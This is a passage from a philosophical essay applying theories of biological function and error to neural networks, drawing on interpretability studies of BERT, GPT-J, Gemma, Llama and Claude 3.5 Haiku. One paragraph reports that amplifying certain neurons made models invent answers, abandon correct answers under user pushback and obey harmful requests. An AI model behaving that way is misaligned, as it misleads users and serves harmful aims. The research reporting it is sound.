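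Jerry Fodor argued that evolutionary history cannot determine whether frogs snap at flies or at small dark moving things. If the two always coincided in the frog's habitat, snapping at either was equally useful. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's pumping and thumping also coincide, but only pumping helped hearts to spread. This reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because frogs got food by detecting small dark moving things, so both features played a causal role.

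| View | What the signal means | Is the pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Nicholas Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Yes |
| Fodor's objection | History leaves it open | No definite answer |

Neander's view still allows for errors. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, which are not small dark moving things of the right kind. Daniel Dennett and David Papineau think the meaning may be indeterminate in an animal this simple, and that this is no great problem.

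Everyone in this dispute can agree on how the frog's eyes and brain work. They disagree about which part of the frog's history sets the standard for error, so studying more anatomy would not settle whether the frog's response to the pellet is one. A reasonable compromise is that the detector worked but the feeding failed.

The frog also shows why a high error rate need not mean a malfunction. Suppose a snap costs one unit of energy, a catch provides ten, and a proportion p of the frog's targets are food. Compared with not snapping, the average gain is:

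gain per snap = 10p − 1

The frog's average net gain per snap is positive whenever more than a tenth of the targets are food. If a fifth are food, the frog gains an average of one unit per snap, although 80% of its snaps catch nothing. Selection could then favour the detector even though, on Millikan's reading, its signal is usually false. In a laboratory with only pellets, a frog with the same detector would lose one unit per snap.

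### Training as a kind of selection

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the historical account to language models. Training is a form of artificial selection, and the function of a configuration of weights comes from its role in reducing the loss. The paper calls one difference crucial: mutations are random, while training adjusts weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, each step changes a weight w to:

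w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, η sets the step size, and ∂L/∂w measures how fast the loss would rise if w alone increased slightly. This difference matters less than it might seem, because a proper function requires only that a part's effects explain why it is there, and the weights have their values largely because of how they affected the loss.

The lack of copying is a bigger problem. Millikan's definition requires competing lineages, but training usually adjusts a single network. Some philosophers define selection more broadly. Dretske and Papineau allow functions that come from learning, and Justin Garson proposes that a process need only retain some items and not others, as may happen with connections in a growing brain. Training fits this broader definition well. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise favours a theory by Nicholas Shea that drops many of the evolutionary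 requirements.

A component's presence in a trained network doesn't show that training selected it for anything. It may be a leftover from the random starting weights or a side effect of something useful. Ablation measures what a component contributes to the finished network, which is its function in Cummins's sense, but not whether training selected it for that contribution. Evidence about selection would have to come from training itself, for example from measuring whether the loss fell as the component developed.

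A language model also goes through several stages of training with different goals. The first stage, pretraining, mostly selects for predicting missing words, which has no obvious connection with truth. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses a suggestion by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that later training can reward answers that match the world, and so might give the model's internal states a function that involves the world. Biologists face a similar question with a penguin's flippers, which descend from wings that evolution selected for flight. One version of the historical account counts only recent selection, so flight is no longer the flippers' function. For networks, this version would give priority to the last stage of training that affected a component.

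The most important difference between evolution and training is that evolution has no designer, whereas people choose a training loss as a stand-in for what they want. A trained component may therefore have two functions, one from what training rewarded and another from what its designers intended. Millikan's theory allows for both, because it also derives the functions of tools from human purposes.

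### Three ways to fail

Errors that look alike can result from three different failures. In a malfunction, a part does not do what it was selected to do, as in the frog with a damaged thalamus. A network can also malfunction after a bad edit, as OLMo-2 arguably did when it made arithmetic mistakes after Merullo and colleagues removed some of its weights.

In a misfire, the part does what it always did, but in conditions where that no longer helps. Dretske's example is an ocean bacterium with internal magnets that guide it down towards sediment with little oxygen, where it can live. Someone who holds a bar magnet above the bacteria can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them even though their internal magnets still work. The word-overlap rule misfires similarly on HANS.

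In a mismatch, the part does what training rewarded, under conditions similar to training, but people never wanted that behavior. For example, pretraining rewards a language model for continuing famous passages word for word, so the model may recite a copyrighted passage to a user.

| Failure | Does the part do what selection favoured? | Are conditions like those of training? | Natural remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
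| Malfunction | No | They may be | Restore the part |
| Misfire | Yes | No | Restore the old conditions or train on the new ones |
| Mismatch | Yes | Yes | Change what training rewards |

Only a malfunction is a fault in the part itself, and even then the standard for judging the part comes from its history. Malfunctions should be rare in unedited networks, because weights do not wear out and computers can copy them exactly. Most rules that researchers call biased heuristics are therefore more likely to be misfires or mismatches than malfunctions.

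Whether an error is a misfire or a mismatch can depend on people's aims. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier used the hospital as a cue. If its designers wanted a single ranking of patients from the two training hospitals, the cue was useful there and misfired in Indiana. If they wanted it to judge only how the lungs looked, there was a mismatch from the start, even while its scores were high.

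### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a mechanism in one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that raises the same questions as the frog. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes their study of the model, which was released in October 2024. They built a more interpretable stand-in for it with 30 million features, many of which respond to recognisable concepts. They used the stand-in to trace how features affect one another and the answer, then tested the results by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

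When Lindsey and colleagues had the model continue a text about what sport "Michael Batkin" plays, it wrote "pickleball". Pretraining encourages such guesses because the name of a sport nearly always comes next in such a sentence. When they asked the model the question in its role as an assistant, it replied that it could not find a sports figure of that name. Fine-tuning, the later training for that role, had taught it not to guess.

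The assistant's reply depended on "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. A familiar name activates features that Lindsey and colleagues label "known answer" and "known entity", and these suppress the default. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and the model answered correctly. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes began its answer with a word such as "Hypothetical", as if uncertain.

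The mechanism failed when the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though less so than for Jordan, and substantially weakening them made the model decline to answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model answered that it could not name a paper with confidence.

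This evidence has limits. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the changes needed for interesting effects were large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Earlier work supports the general picture. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found directions in language models' internal activity that track whether a model recognises an athlete or a film, and used them to make models refuse questions about entities the models recognised.

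As with the frog, whether the features were inaccurate in Karpathy's case depends on what they represent. They were accurate if they represent that a name is familiar, because the model did recognise his, but inaccurate if they represent that the model can answer the question. Calling them "known answer" features assumes the second reading, but the same measurements would fit either.

A malfunction seems unlikely, since nothing suggests that the features were damaged or had stopped doing what they did in training. To decide between a misfire and a mismatch, we need to know what fine-tuning rewarded. Suppose it gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −k for a wrong answer. If the model would be right with probability p, the average reward for answering is:

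p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns 0, answering is better than declining when the chance of being right, p, is greater than k/(1 + k). Suppose k is 1, and the model was right 80% of the time on fine-tuning questions about familiar people. Answering then earned 0.6 points on average, so training would have favoured features that suppress the default of declining for familiar names. If users later ask for specific papers, which the model gets right only 30% of the time, the same features misfire because answering now earns −0.4 points on average.

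If k is 0, answering is worth 0.3 points even on the questions about papers, so inventing a title scores better than declining. In that case, users who object to invented papers have found a mismatch, and more training with the same rewards would not remove it. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* describes a similar problem, in which training on human feedback rewards models for sounding confident when "I don't know" would be more accurate. That claim is about models in general and is not evidence about this one, whose fine-tuning did discourage some guesses.

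Either history could produce the same weights. Someone who examined only the network could find the features and measure their effects, but could not tell whether to call the Karpathy answer a misfire or a mismatch.

### Reliable processes and the evil demon

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about when a belief is justified. Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" made reliabilism a leading theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight but not wishful thinking. Reliability is a success rate, so it depends on the environment, as a network's error rate does.

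Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer raised a problem for this view in the 1980s, now known as the new evil demon problem. It concerns a person who has exactly your experiences and reasons exactly as you do, but whose experiences all come from a deceiving demon. This person's perceptual beliefs are nearly all false, so their perception is unreliable and, according to the simplest form of reliabilism, those beliefs are unjustified. Yet most people feel that the victim's beliefs are as justified as yours.

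Suppose the demon has another victim who ignores the experiences and believes whatever comes to mind. Both victims are almost always wrong, but the first still seems to reason better. This suggests that the internal quality of a process matters as well as how often it is right. Part of that quality might be coherence, since inconsistent beliefs are a fault in any environment. But the careless victim's beliefs could be consistent too.

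The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* discusses several replies on behalf of reliabilism. One is to deny that the victim's beliefs are justified. Another, which Goldman gave in 1986, is to judge a process by its reliability in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. *Rule Reliabilism and The Evil-Demon Problem* explains the two stages of Goldman's theory: a belief is justified if the right rules permit it, and rules are right if they are reliable in normal worlds. Perception is reliable in normal worlds, so the careful victim's beliefs are justified even in the demon's world. The careless victim's method would be unreliable in normal worlds, so the theory can explain the difference between the two victims without appealing to anything purely internal.

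The standard is still relational under this reply, because reliability is judged in a reference environment instead of the victim's actual one. The reply also makes justification depend on our beliefs about the world, some of which may be wrong. If a demon had been deceiving all of us, "normal worlds" would be nothing like the actual world, and our perception would still count as reliable.

Anyone who judges a network's rule by its performance on "normal" data has to choose which data count as normal. The word-overlap rule looks fairly good if MNLI is normal, and much worse if normal text contains many pairs with subject and object swapped. Always treating the training set as normal would make nearly every rule a network learns look acceptable, since training favours rules that do well on that set.

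## Whether right and wrong answers come from different parts of a network

If a network's wrong answers came from separate components, researchers could remove those components and keep the rest, whatever mix of inputs users sent. Nobody would have to decide which data count as normal. An error is separable in this sense if removing some set of components reduces it without making the network worse on the cases it got right.

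To test this, a researcher needs one collection of inputs on which the network often errs and another on which it is usually right. Removing the components should then have these effects:

- Accuracy rises on the inputs where the network often errs.
- Accuracy stays the same on the inputs where it is usually right.
- Removing random sets of the same size does not do as well.

The comparison with random sets matters because any damage to a network can correct a few mistakes. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 200 of them wrong, and removing some random components flips 4% of its answers. About 8 of the 200 wrong answers become right, and about 32 of the 800 right answers become wrong. A researcher who looked only at the 200 wrong answers would see the 8 corrections and report a partial repair.

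The choice of collections matters too. If a component merely pushes the network towards "yes", removing it will correct some wrong "yes" answers and spoil some right ones. Few of the spoiled answers will show up if the answer to most questions in the second collection is "no".

This test already involves two distributions and a task, so an error can pass it only relative to them. Often the removal does some harm, and then the verdict also depends on how common each kind of input is. If a share s of inputs come from the collection where the network often errs, overall accuracy changes by:

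s · gain − (1 − s) · loss

The removal improves overall accuracy when s, the share of users' inputs that resemble the first collection, is greater than loss/(gain + loss). For example, if the removal raises accuracy by 8 points on the first collection and lowers it by 2 on the other, s must be greater than one fifth.

### The heads that all of BERT's subnetworks share

Bhaskar and colleagues came close to running this test on the word-overlap rule. They trained a BERT network on MNLI, then looked for smaller networks inside it by switching off attention heads and MLP layers, replacing each one's output with its average. With the weights frozen, an optimisation procedure switched off a chosen share of these components while keeping the predictions as close as possible to the full network's. They ran the procedure with 12 random seeds.

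With about half the components off, all 12 subnetworks scored within 3 points of the full network on MNLI, but their HANS scores varied widely. On pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the answer is "no", their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, while the full network got 33.0%. But the subnetwork that scored 50.2% got only 19.5% of the pairs with swapped subject and object right, compared with 86.7% for the full network.

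One explanation is that BERT contains separate circuits for the overlap rule and for a better rule, like the memorising and generalising circuits that compete during grokking. If so, subnetworks that follow the overlap rule should share few heads with those that only partly follow it. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by switching off 70% of the components, which left subnetworks that got almost none of the "no" pairs in HANS right but still scored 74–76% on MNLI. Nine heads appeared in all 12 of these subnetworks and in all 12 of the larger ones. Chance doesn't explain this, because if each of the 12 sparser subnetworks had kept a random 30% of BERT's 144 heads, the expected number common to all 12 would be 144 × 0.3¹², or about 0.00008.

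The same nine heads were already in the subnetworks of an earlier version of the network, saved just before its accuracy on HANS began to rise. As training continued, more and more components were needed to match the full network's accuracy on HANS, whereas in grokking the number falls when the generalising circuit takes over. BERT seems to have improved by adding heads to the nine rather than replacing them.

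Four of the nine heads mostly attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other, and some of the rest attend to neighbouring words. They look like the working parts of the overlap rule, which makes them natural candidates for removal. The effects of removing heads from the full network were:

| Heads removed | MNLI | Swapped subject and object | "If" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
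| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| Three early heads together | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 37.6% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |

Removing three of the early heads did little harm on MNLI but almost eliminated the right answers on swapped pairs. The network answered "yes" to about 96% of those pairs, far more than if it had been guessing, so the heads had been helping it answer "no". Bhaskar and colleagues explain that later heads build on the output of these early ones. This makes sense for swapped pairs, because a network has to match "doctor" with "doctor" before it can detect that the doctor has moved from subject to object. Removing the three heads one at a time lowered accuracy on these pairs by 16, 18 and 41 points. Together, these losses are smaller than the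 83 points lost when all three were removed at once, which suggests that the heads partly compensate for one another.

The control is weaker than it could be because it averages the effects of removing single heads, not random sets of three. But removing a head outside the nine causes an average loss of only 0.5 points, so removing three random heads is very unlikely to cause a loss of 83.

The two late heads in the table are better candidates for faulty parts. Removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on "if" pairs by 8.1 points and lowered it on MNLI by 1.8 points. By the formula above, removing this head would help users whose inputs were more than 18% "if" pairs and otherwise resembled MNLI. For head 11 in layer 8, the threshold is 33%.

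All the HANS pairs in the table have "no" as the right answer, so removing these heads might have helped only by making the network less likely to answer "yes". The study's results for GPT-2, an early language model that Bhaskar and colleagues also trained on MNLI, help test this because they include pairs in which "since" replaces "if", as in "Since the artist slept, the actor ran", and the right answer becomes "yes". Removing one head raised accuracy by 10.2 points on "if" pairs and lowered it by 3.7 on "since" pairs. Removing another lowered accuracy by 12.9 points on "if" pairs and raised it by 3.6 on "since" pairs. These two heads seem partly to shift the balance between the two answers. Removing a third head raised accuracy by 7.1 points on "if" pairs and lowered it by only 0.4 on "since" pairs and 1.1 on MNLI. This is the closest the study comes to finding a separable error, but it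 is one of the best results among the 12 heads that GPT-2's subnetworks shared, so it will look good partly by luck.

Bhaskar and colleagues found a similar pattern, with smaller effects, in RoBERTa, a network much like BERT. All of these networks are small, with around 125 million parameters, and the researchers warn that models with seven billion or more may generalise in a different way.

### Copying a wrong label

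Evidence for separability in a larger model comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*. They showed language models up to 40 labelled examples of a task, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new case to label. In one condition all the examples had correct labels. In another they were consistently wrong, so that every positive review had the label "negative" and vice versa. Across 14 datasets, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, averaged 65.5% accuracy after correct examples and 37.4% after wrong ones. (These figures correct for a model's general preference for certain labels.)

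When GPT-J was made to answer partway through its layers, correct and wrong examples led to similar accuracy up to about the middle of the network. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. Removing only the attention heads in the later layers raised accuracy after wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.6% and lowered it after correct ones by about one percentage point. Removing only the later MLP layers had little effect. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, removing the later attention heads did not help.

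To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues scored each one by where it looked when the model was about to label a new case:

score = attention to labels of examples from the same class − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

Attention heads were scored on a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals. Given a new vegetable, a high-scoring head attends to the labels that followed earlier vegetables. Removing the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples on the 14 other datasets. It lowered accuracy after correct examples by 1.3 points on average. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy after wrong examples.

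The results behind these averages varied widely. The removal closed about 55% of the gap on one set of film reviews, but only 15% on an inference dataset called SICK, where it lowered performance after correct examples by 3.6 points. On a hate-speech dataset, it closed 29% of the gap but lowered performance after correct examples by 6 points. When only half of the examples had wrong labels, it closed 15% of the gap on average, but widened it by about 20% on SICK.

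Pretraining may explain why the results on some datasets still roughly pass the test for separability. The five heads copy the label that went with similar examples, whether it is right or wrong, so removing them after correct examples should reduce accuracy unless the model can find the answer another way. For a film review it usually can, because it learned during pretraining what a positive review looks like. Halawi and colleagues also tried replacing "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", whose meanings a model can learn only from the examples. With wrong examples, stopping the model early still gave better-than-chance accuracy for the ordinary labels, but not for A and B. The model probably relies much more on heads that copy labels when the examples are its only source for the answer.

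Halawi and colleagues call these heads "false induction heads". An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what came next. "False" describes the labels in the examples, which count as false when they differ from the dataset's official answers. If a company marked complaints as "positive" because they lead to sales calls, a model that followed those examples would be doing what the company wanted.

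### Adding one too many

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a similar behaviour but counted it as a success. They showed models sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. They scored 7 rather than 6 as correct because it continues the pattern. After 16 examples, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time.

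They traced the extra step to six attention heads, mostly in late layers, which attend from the new sum to the answers of earlier ones. To remove the heads' contribution, they replaced each head's output with the one it produced when the examples showed ordinary addition. Accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to ordinary addition, which it got right every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

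Each head supplies part of the step. Ye and colleagues prompted the model only to repeat a digit x, and added the heads' outputs to its activity. One head mainly raised the score of x + 1, while another raised the scores of all the digits above x. Together with three weaker heads, they made the model favour x + 1.

If the same experiment had scored answers by ordinary arithmetic, it would have been a clear demonstration of a separable error. Removing six heads would have stopped the model from adding one too many without impairing its addition. The measurements fit either description because Ye and colleagues chose which answer to count as correct.

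The six heads also contribute to other tasks. Removing them reduced accuracy on a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet, and on multiple-choice questions where the examples always gave the letter after the right one. Accuracy did not fall to zero in either case, so other components must help too.

Base-8 addition is the most informative of these tasks. It has no digits 8 or 9, so 8 in ordinary numbers becomes 10. When the last digits of two numbers add up to less than 8, the sum looks the same in both systems. Otherwise the ordinary answer needs adjusting, and the model uses the six heads to do this. Ye and colleagues tested 100 sums of each kind:

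| Kind of sum | Example in base 8 | Ordinary answer | Correct with the heads | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment needed | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | 93 | 100 |
| Both digits need adjusting | 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | 16 | 0 |
| Only the last digit needs adjusting | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | 14 | 0 |

Without the heads, the model gives the ordinary answer every time. This improves accuracy on sums that need no adjustment, because the heads sometimes change an answer that was already right. On the other sums, every right answer depends on the heads. Suppose 80% of the base-8 sums on a worksheet need no adjustment and the rest are split equally between the other kinds. Removing the heads then raises overall accuracy by 2.6 points. If the last digits are random instead, only 36 sums in 64 need no adjustment, and removing the same heads from the same model lowers accuracy by 2.6 points.

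Ye and colleagues describe the model's approach to base-8 addition as an unintended shortcut, since it adjusts ordinary sums without reliably identifying which ones need adjusting. The same heads that carry out the intended step in off-by-one addition are therefore part of a shortcut in base-8 addition.

The heads that Halawi and colleagues found may not be the same ones. The two groups studied different models and selected heads in different ways, and nobody has shown that the two sets coincide in any one model. The heads in GPT-J copy a label, whereas those in Gemma-2 apply a change to an answer the model has already worked out. Both sets attend to the answers in the examples and make the model follow the pattern. Whether this helps depends on whether the user wants the pattern continued.

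### Two routes for copying text

Some mechanisms use largely separate parts of a network. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two sets of attention heads that language models use to copy from earlier text. Token heads copy one token at a time. Concept heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning as a unit. The researchers ranked all the heads in several models by how much they did each job, and the tops of the two rankings had little overlap.

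They then removed the highest-ranked heads of each kind from Llama-2, a model with seven billion parameters. Without its token heads, the model could no longer copy strings of random tokens, but it could still translate lists of words and give synonyms. Without its concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, and could still copy random tokens. Copying ordinary English words survived either removal, since both routes lead to the right answer. (The results were similar for two of the other three models but less clear for Pythia.)

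When Feucht and colleagues asked models without their top 32 token heads to repeat a passage, the models paraphrased it. One rewrote a loop in a computer program as a single line. Someone checking a quotation would consider this an error, while someone who wanted the text reworded would consider it an improvement. Researchers can separate the heads without knowing what the user asked for, but they need to know that before calling one set the source of the errors.

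This network contains distinct mechanisms that researchers can remove independently. Whether its right answers depend on one mechanism and its wrong answers on another is a separate question, and the answer can change from one task to the next even if the mechanisms stay the same.

### Retraining the last layer

A well-known result suggests that the problem often lies in how a network uses its features, not in the features themselves. A classifier's final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) claims that retraining these weights alone can stop a network from relying on a misleading cue. Its explanation is that ordinary training already teaches a network the features people want it to use, along with the ones they don't.

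The retraining changes only the last layer and uses a small dataset balanced across groups. For a pneumonia classifier, the groups could be patients with and without pneumonia at each of two hospitals. If all four groups are the same size, the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis, so the new weights should rely on it less. If this works, the network already had the means to give the right answers, which strongly supports separability.

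Retraining a classifier on a balanced dataset requires someone to choose which groups to balance. If they balance by hospital, the retrained classifier may still rely on the patient's age. They also need to know every patient's hospital and correct diagnosis to build the dataset. The balanced dataset therefore determines both which answers count as right and the distribution on which accuracy is measured.

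A cue can also remain useful after it has stopped predicting the answer. Suppose a bright scanner makes lungs look cloudier, so that the features for cloudiness and brightness have a correlation of 0.6 among patients with the same diagnosis. In the balanced dataset, brightness alone doesn't predict the diagnosis, and a classifier using only cloudiness is right 90% of the time. If both features follow bell curves with the same spread, the best classifier subtracts 0.6 times the brightness score from the cloudiness score. This removes much of the scanner's effect and raises accuracy to 94.5%. Treating brightness as a shortcut and deleting it would remove this correction. Similarly, later components of BERT can use information about overlap from its early heads to avoid the errors that overlap alone would cause.

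Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer re-training on realistic medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy on the group where a network does worst, but the network remains susceptible to misleading cues. This may be because a single feature can mix useful and misleading information, in which case no choice of final weights will separate them.

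### Gender in a profession classifier

If features or heads mix several kinds of information, researchers may be able to separate errors from correct answers better by using finer components. An attention head can do more than one job. In Llama-2, for example, the head that Feucht and colleagues ranked third for copying single tokens also attends to the ends of words, as concept heads do.

The best example of a successful separation at a finer level is in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using a small language model's internal activity as input. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are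 active at once. They found the features that most affected the classifier's answers, read the texts that activated each one, and removed the features that seemed to be about gender.

The edited classifier identified professions much more accurately than before on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses, while removing random features made almost no difference. After further training without the gender features, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. Removing individual neurons was less effective, even when they were chosen using balanced data. This is good evidence that learned features can isolate an error that individual neurons cannot.

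Marks and colleagues relied on their own judgement that gender is irrelevant to someone's profession to choose which features to remove. They did not need balanced data for this, so their method is more useful than last-layer retraining when such data do not exist. The training labels fitted gender exactly as well as profession, so nothing in the training set favoured their judgement. If the purpose had been to sort the biographies by gender, they would have needed to keep the features they removed.

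Removing all gender information from a model can also cause errors. A model that reads "the nurse finished her shift" should infer that the nurse is a woman. In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) tried to remove only the stereotype, such as the expectation that an unspecified nurse is a woman, while keeping the gender information that words such as "she" convey. They reduced the bias attached to gender-neutral profession names with little damage to the model's ability to predict text. Stereotypes and factual gender information were therefore at least partly separable inside the model.

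Even here, the stereotype can lead to right answers. Most nurses are women, so using it would help someone guess the gender of a random nurse, just as knowing how many farmers there are would help someone guess Steve's job. But it leads to errors when a translator has to choose a pronoun for a particular nurse who is a man, and many people would object to its use in a hiring system even if it were accurate on average. Before Limisiewicz and Mareček could look for the difference in the model, they had to decide which words state a person's gender and which only suggest it.

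When one head or neuron takes part in two mechanisms, dividing it into finer components lets researchers remove one mechanism and leave the other. This does not help if a single mechanism produces both right and wrong answers, as a feature that represented only word overlap would.

### Neurons that predict invented answers

Language models often state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that in each of six models, fewer than one in a thousand neurons (single units inside an MLP layer) are enough to predict when the model will hallucinate.

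They asked each model general-knowledge questions from a collection called TriviaQA, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without ever declining. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer while the model was writing the answer:

contribution of neuron j = ‖output due to neuron j‖ / ‖total output of the layer‖

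The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Gao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. The "H-Neurons" are the neurons left with positive weights, which means they contributed more when the answer was wrong.

In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, a classifier using these neurons was right on 83.6% of new TriviaQA answers, against 65.2% for one using the same number of random neurons. It was also right on 95.9% of questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, however, such a classifier was right on only 43.1% of those questions, less than with random neurons.

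Neurons that predict errors may not cause them, so Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, abandon a right answer when a user objected, and obey harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, and that inventing answers is one result of it.

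Whether compliance is an error depends on the request. Gao and colleagues measure a model's tendency to follow misleading text by its accuracy on FaithEval, which counts an answer as correct if it follows the supplied text, even when that text contradicts common knowledge. The test therefore rewards the same behaviour that they treat as over-compliance. Both treatments are reasonable, since a user who asks what a novel says about Marie Curie wants the novel's version, while a user who has pasted in an unreliable web page may not want the page's version.

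Gao and colleagues looked for a set of neurons that could be suppressed safely. They chose how many to include by finding the highest sum of two scores, one for how well the neurons detected wrong answers and one for how well the model did on TriviaQA with them suppressed. A set whose suppression greatly reduced TriviaQA performance was therefore less likely to be chosen, so good performance after suppression is partly a result of the selection. They also state that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination while keeping a model useful.

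Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two models with four billion parameters each. They too could predict wrong answers from very few neurons. But when they suppressed the nine neurons they had selected in Gemma-3 4B, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, slightly more than the fall to 48.2% when they suppressed random neurons in the same layers. Suppressing the selected neurons in the other model, MedGemma, lowered its accuracy on medical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%.

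The classifier could have used other neurons instead of the selected ones. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma-3 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can switch which one it keeps. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that overlapped only moderately, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question. Although neurons are much smaller components than attention heads, selecting neurons did not locate the error more definitely here.

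The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence against separability than it looks, for two reasons. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues changed only those with positive weights. Some of the neurons that Cavus and colleagues suppressed may therefore have been more active when the answer was right. Cavus and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers when labelling the models' responses. If they scored the suppression test the same way, a model that guessed less often would lose accuracy even if it invented fewer answers.

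Suppose that, out of every 1,000 questions, suppressing the nine neurons made the model decline to answer 24 that it used to get right and 50 that it used to get wrong. If a right answer scored 1 point and anything else scored 0, the model's average score would fall by 0.024. If wrong answers scored −1 and declining still scored 0, the average would rise by 0.026, and the neurons would look like a source of errors worth removing.

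## How the labels mislead searches for circuits

The choice of score affects which components researchers find, as well as how they judge the ones they have already found, because many searches for circuits compare a network's activity on two kinds of prompt and measure how a score changes. If the score counts one answer as right, the search sorts components into those that help produce that answer and those that hinder it.

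### The steps of a contrastive search

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, carried out one of the best-known searches of this kind. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The search had five steps:

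1. Choose paired prompts. Each sentence had a partner with the same structure but three unrelated names, so the partner had no repeated name to rule out.
2. Choose a score. Wang and colleagues used the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name.
3. Swap or remove activations. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on the partner sentence.
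4. Rank the components by how much the score changed.
5. Name them, after checking what they attend to and what they add to the output.

Judgements of good and bad enter when researchers choose the prompts, the score and the names. The prompts determine the distribution and the right answers. The score gives each component a sign, and subtracting the two logits in the opposite order would reverse every sign. Researchers then choose names that describe the components based on these signs. Swapping activations and ranking components require technical choices, but no such judgement. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that replacing an activation with zero, with an average or with its value on another prompt can lead to different circuits for the same task.

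A search can also start without a preferred answer. A different researcher, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only a model's weights to measure how well one component's output lines up with what a later component reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the first component writes, R is the matrix through which the second reads, and C lies between 0 and 1. This map doesn't classify components as good or bad, but it shows only which ones could pass information to each other. Finding out what a group of heads does still requires testing the model on a task. For example, removing one group reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7%.

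### Reading a sign as a fault

In the 2022 search, replacing any of three late heads greatly lowered the score. These heads attend to a name and raise its logit, so Wang and colleagues called them "Name Mover Heads". Replacing either L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) or L11H10 greatly raised the score. These two heads also attend to names but lower their logits, and Wang and colleagues called them "Negative Name Mover Heads".

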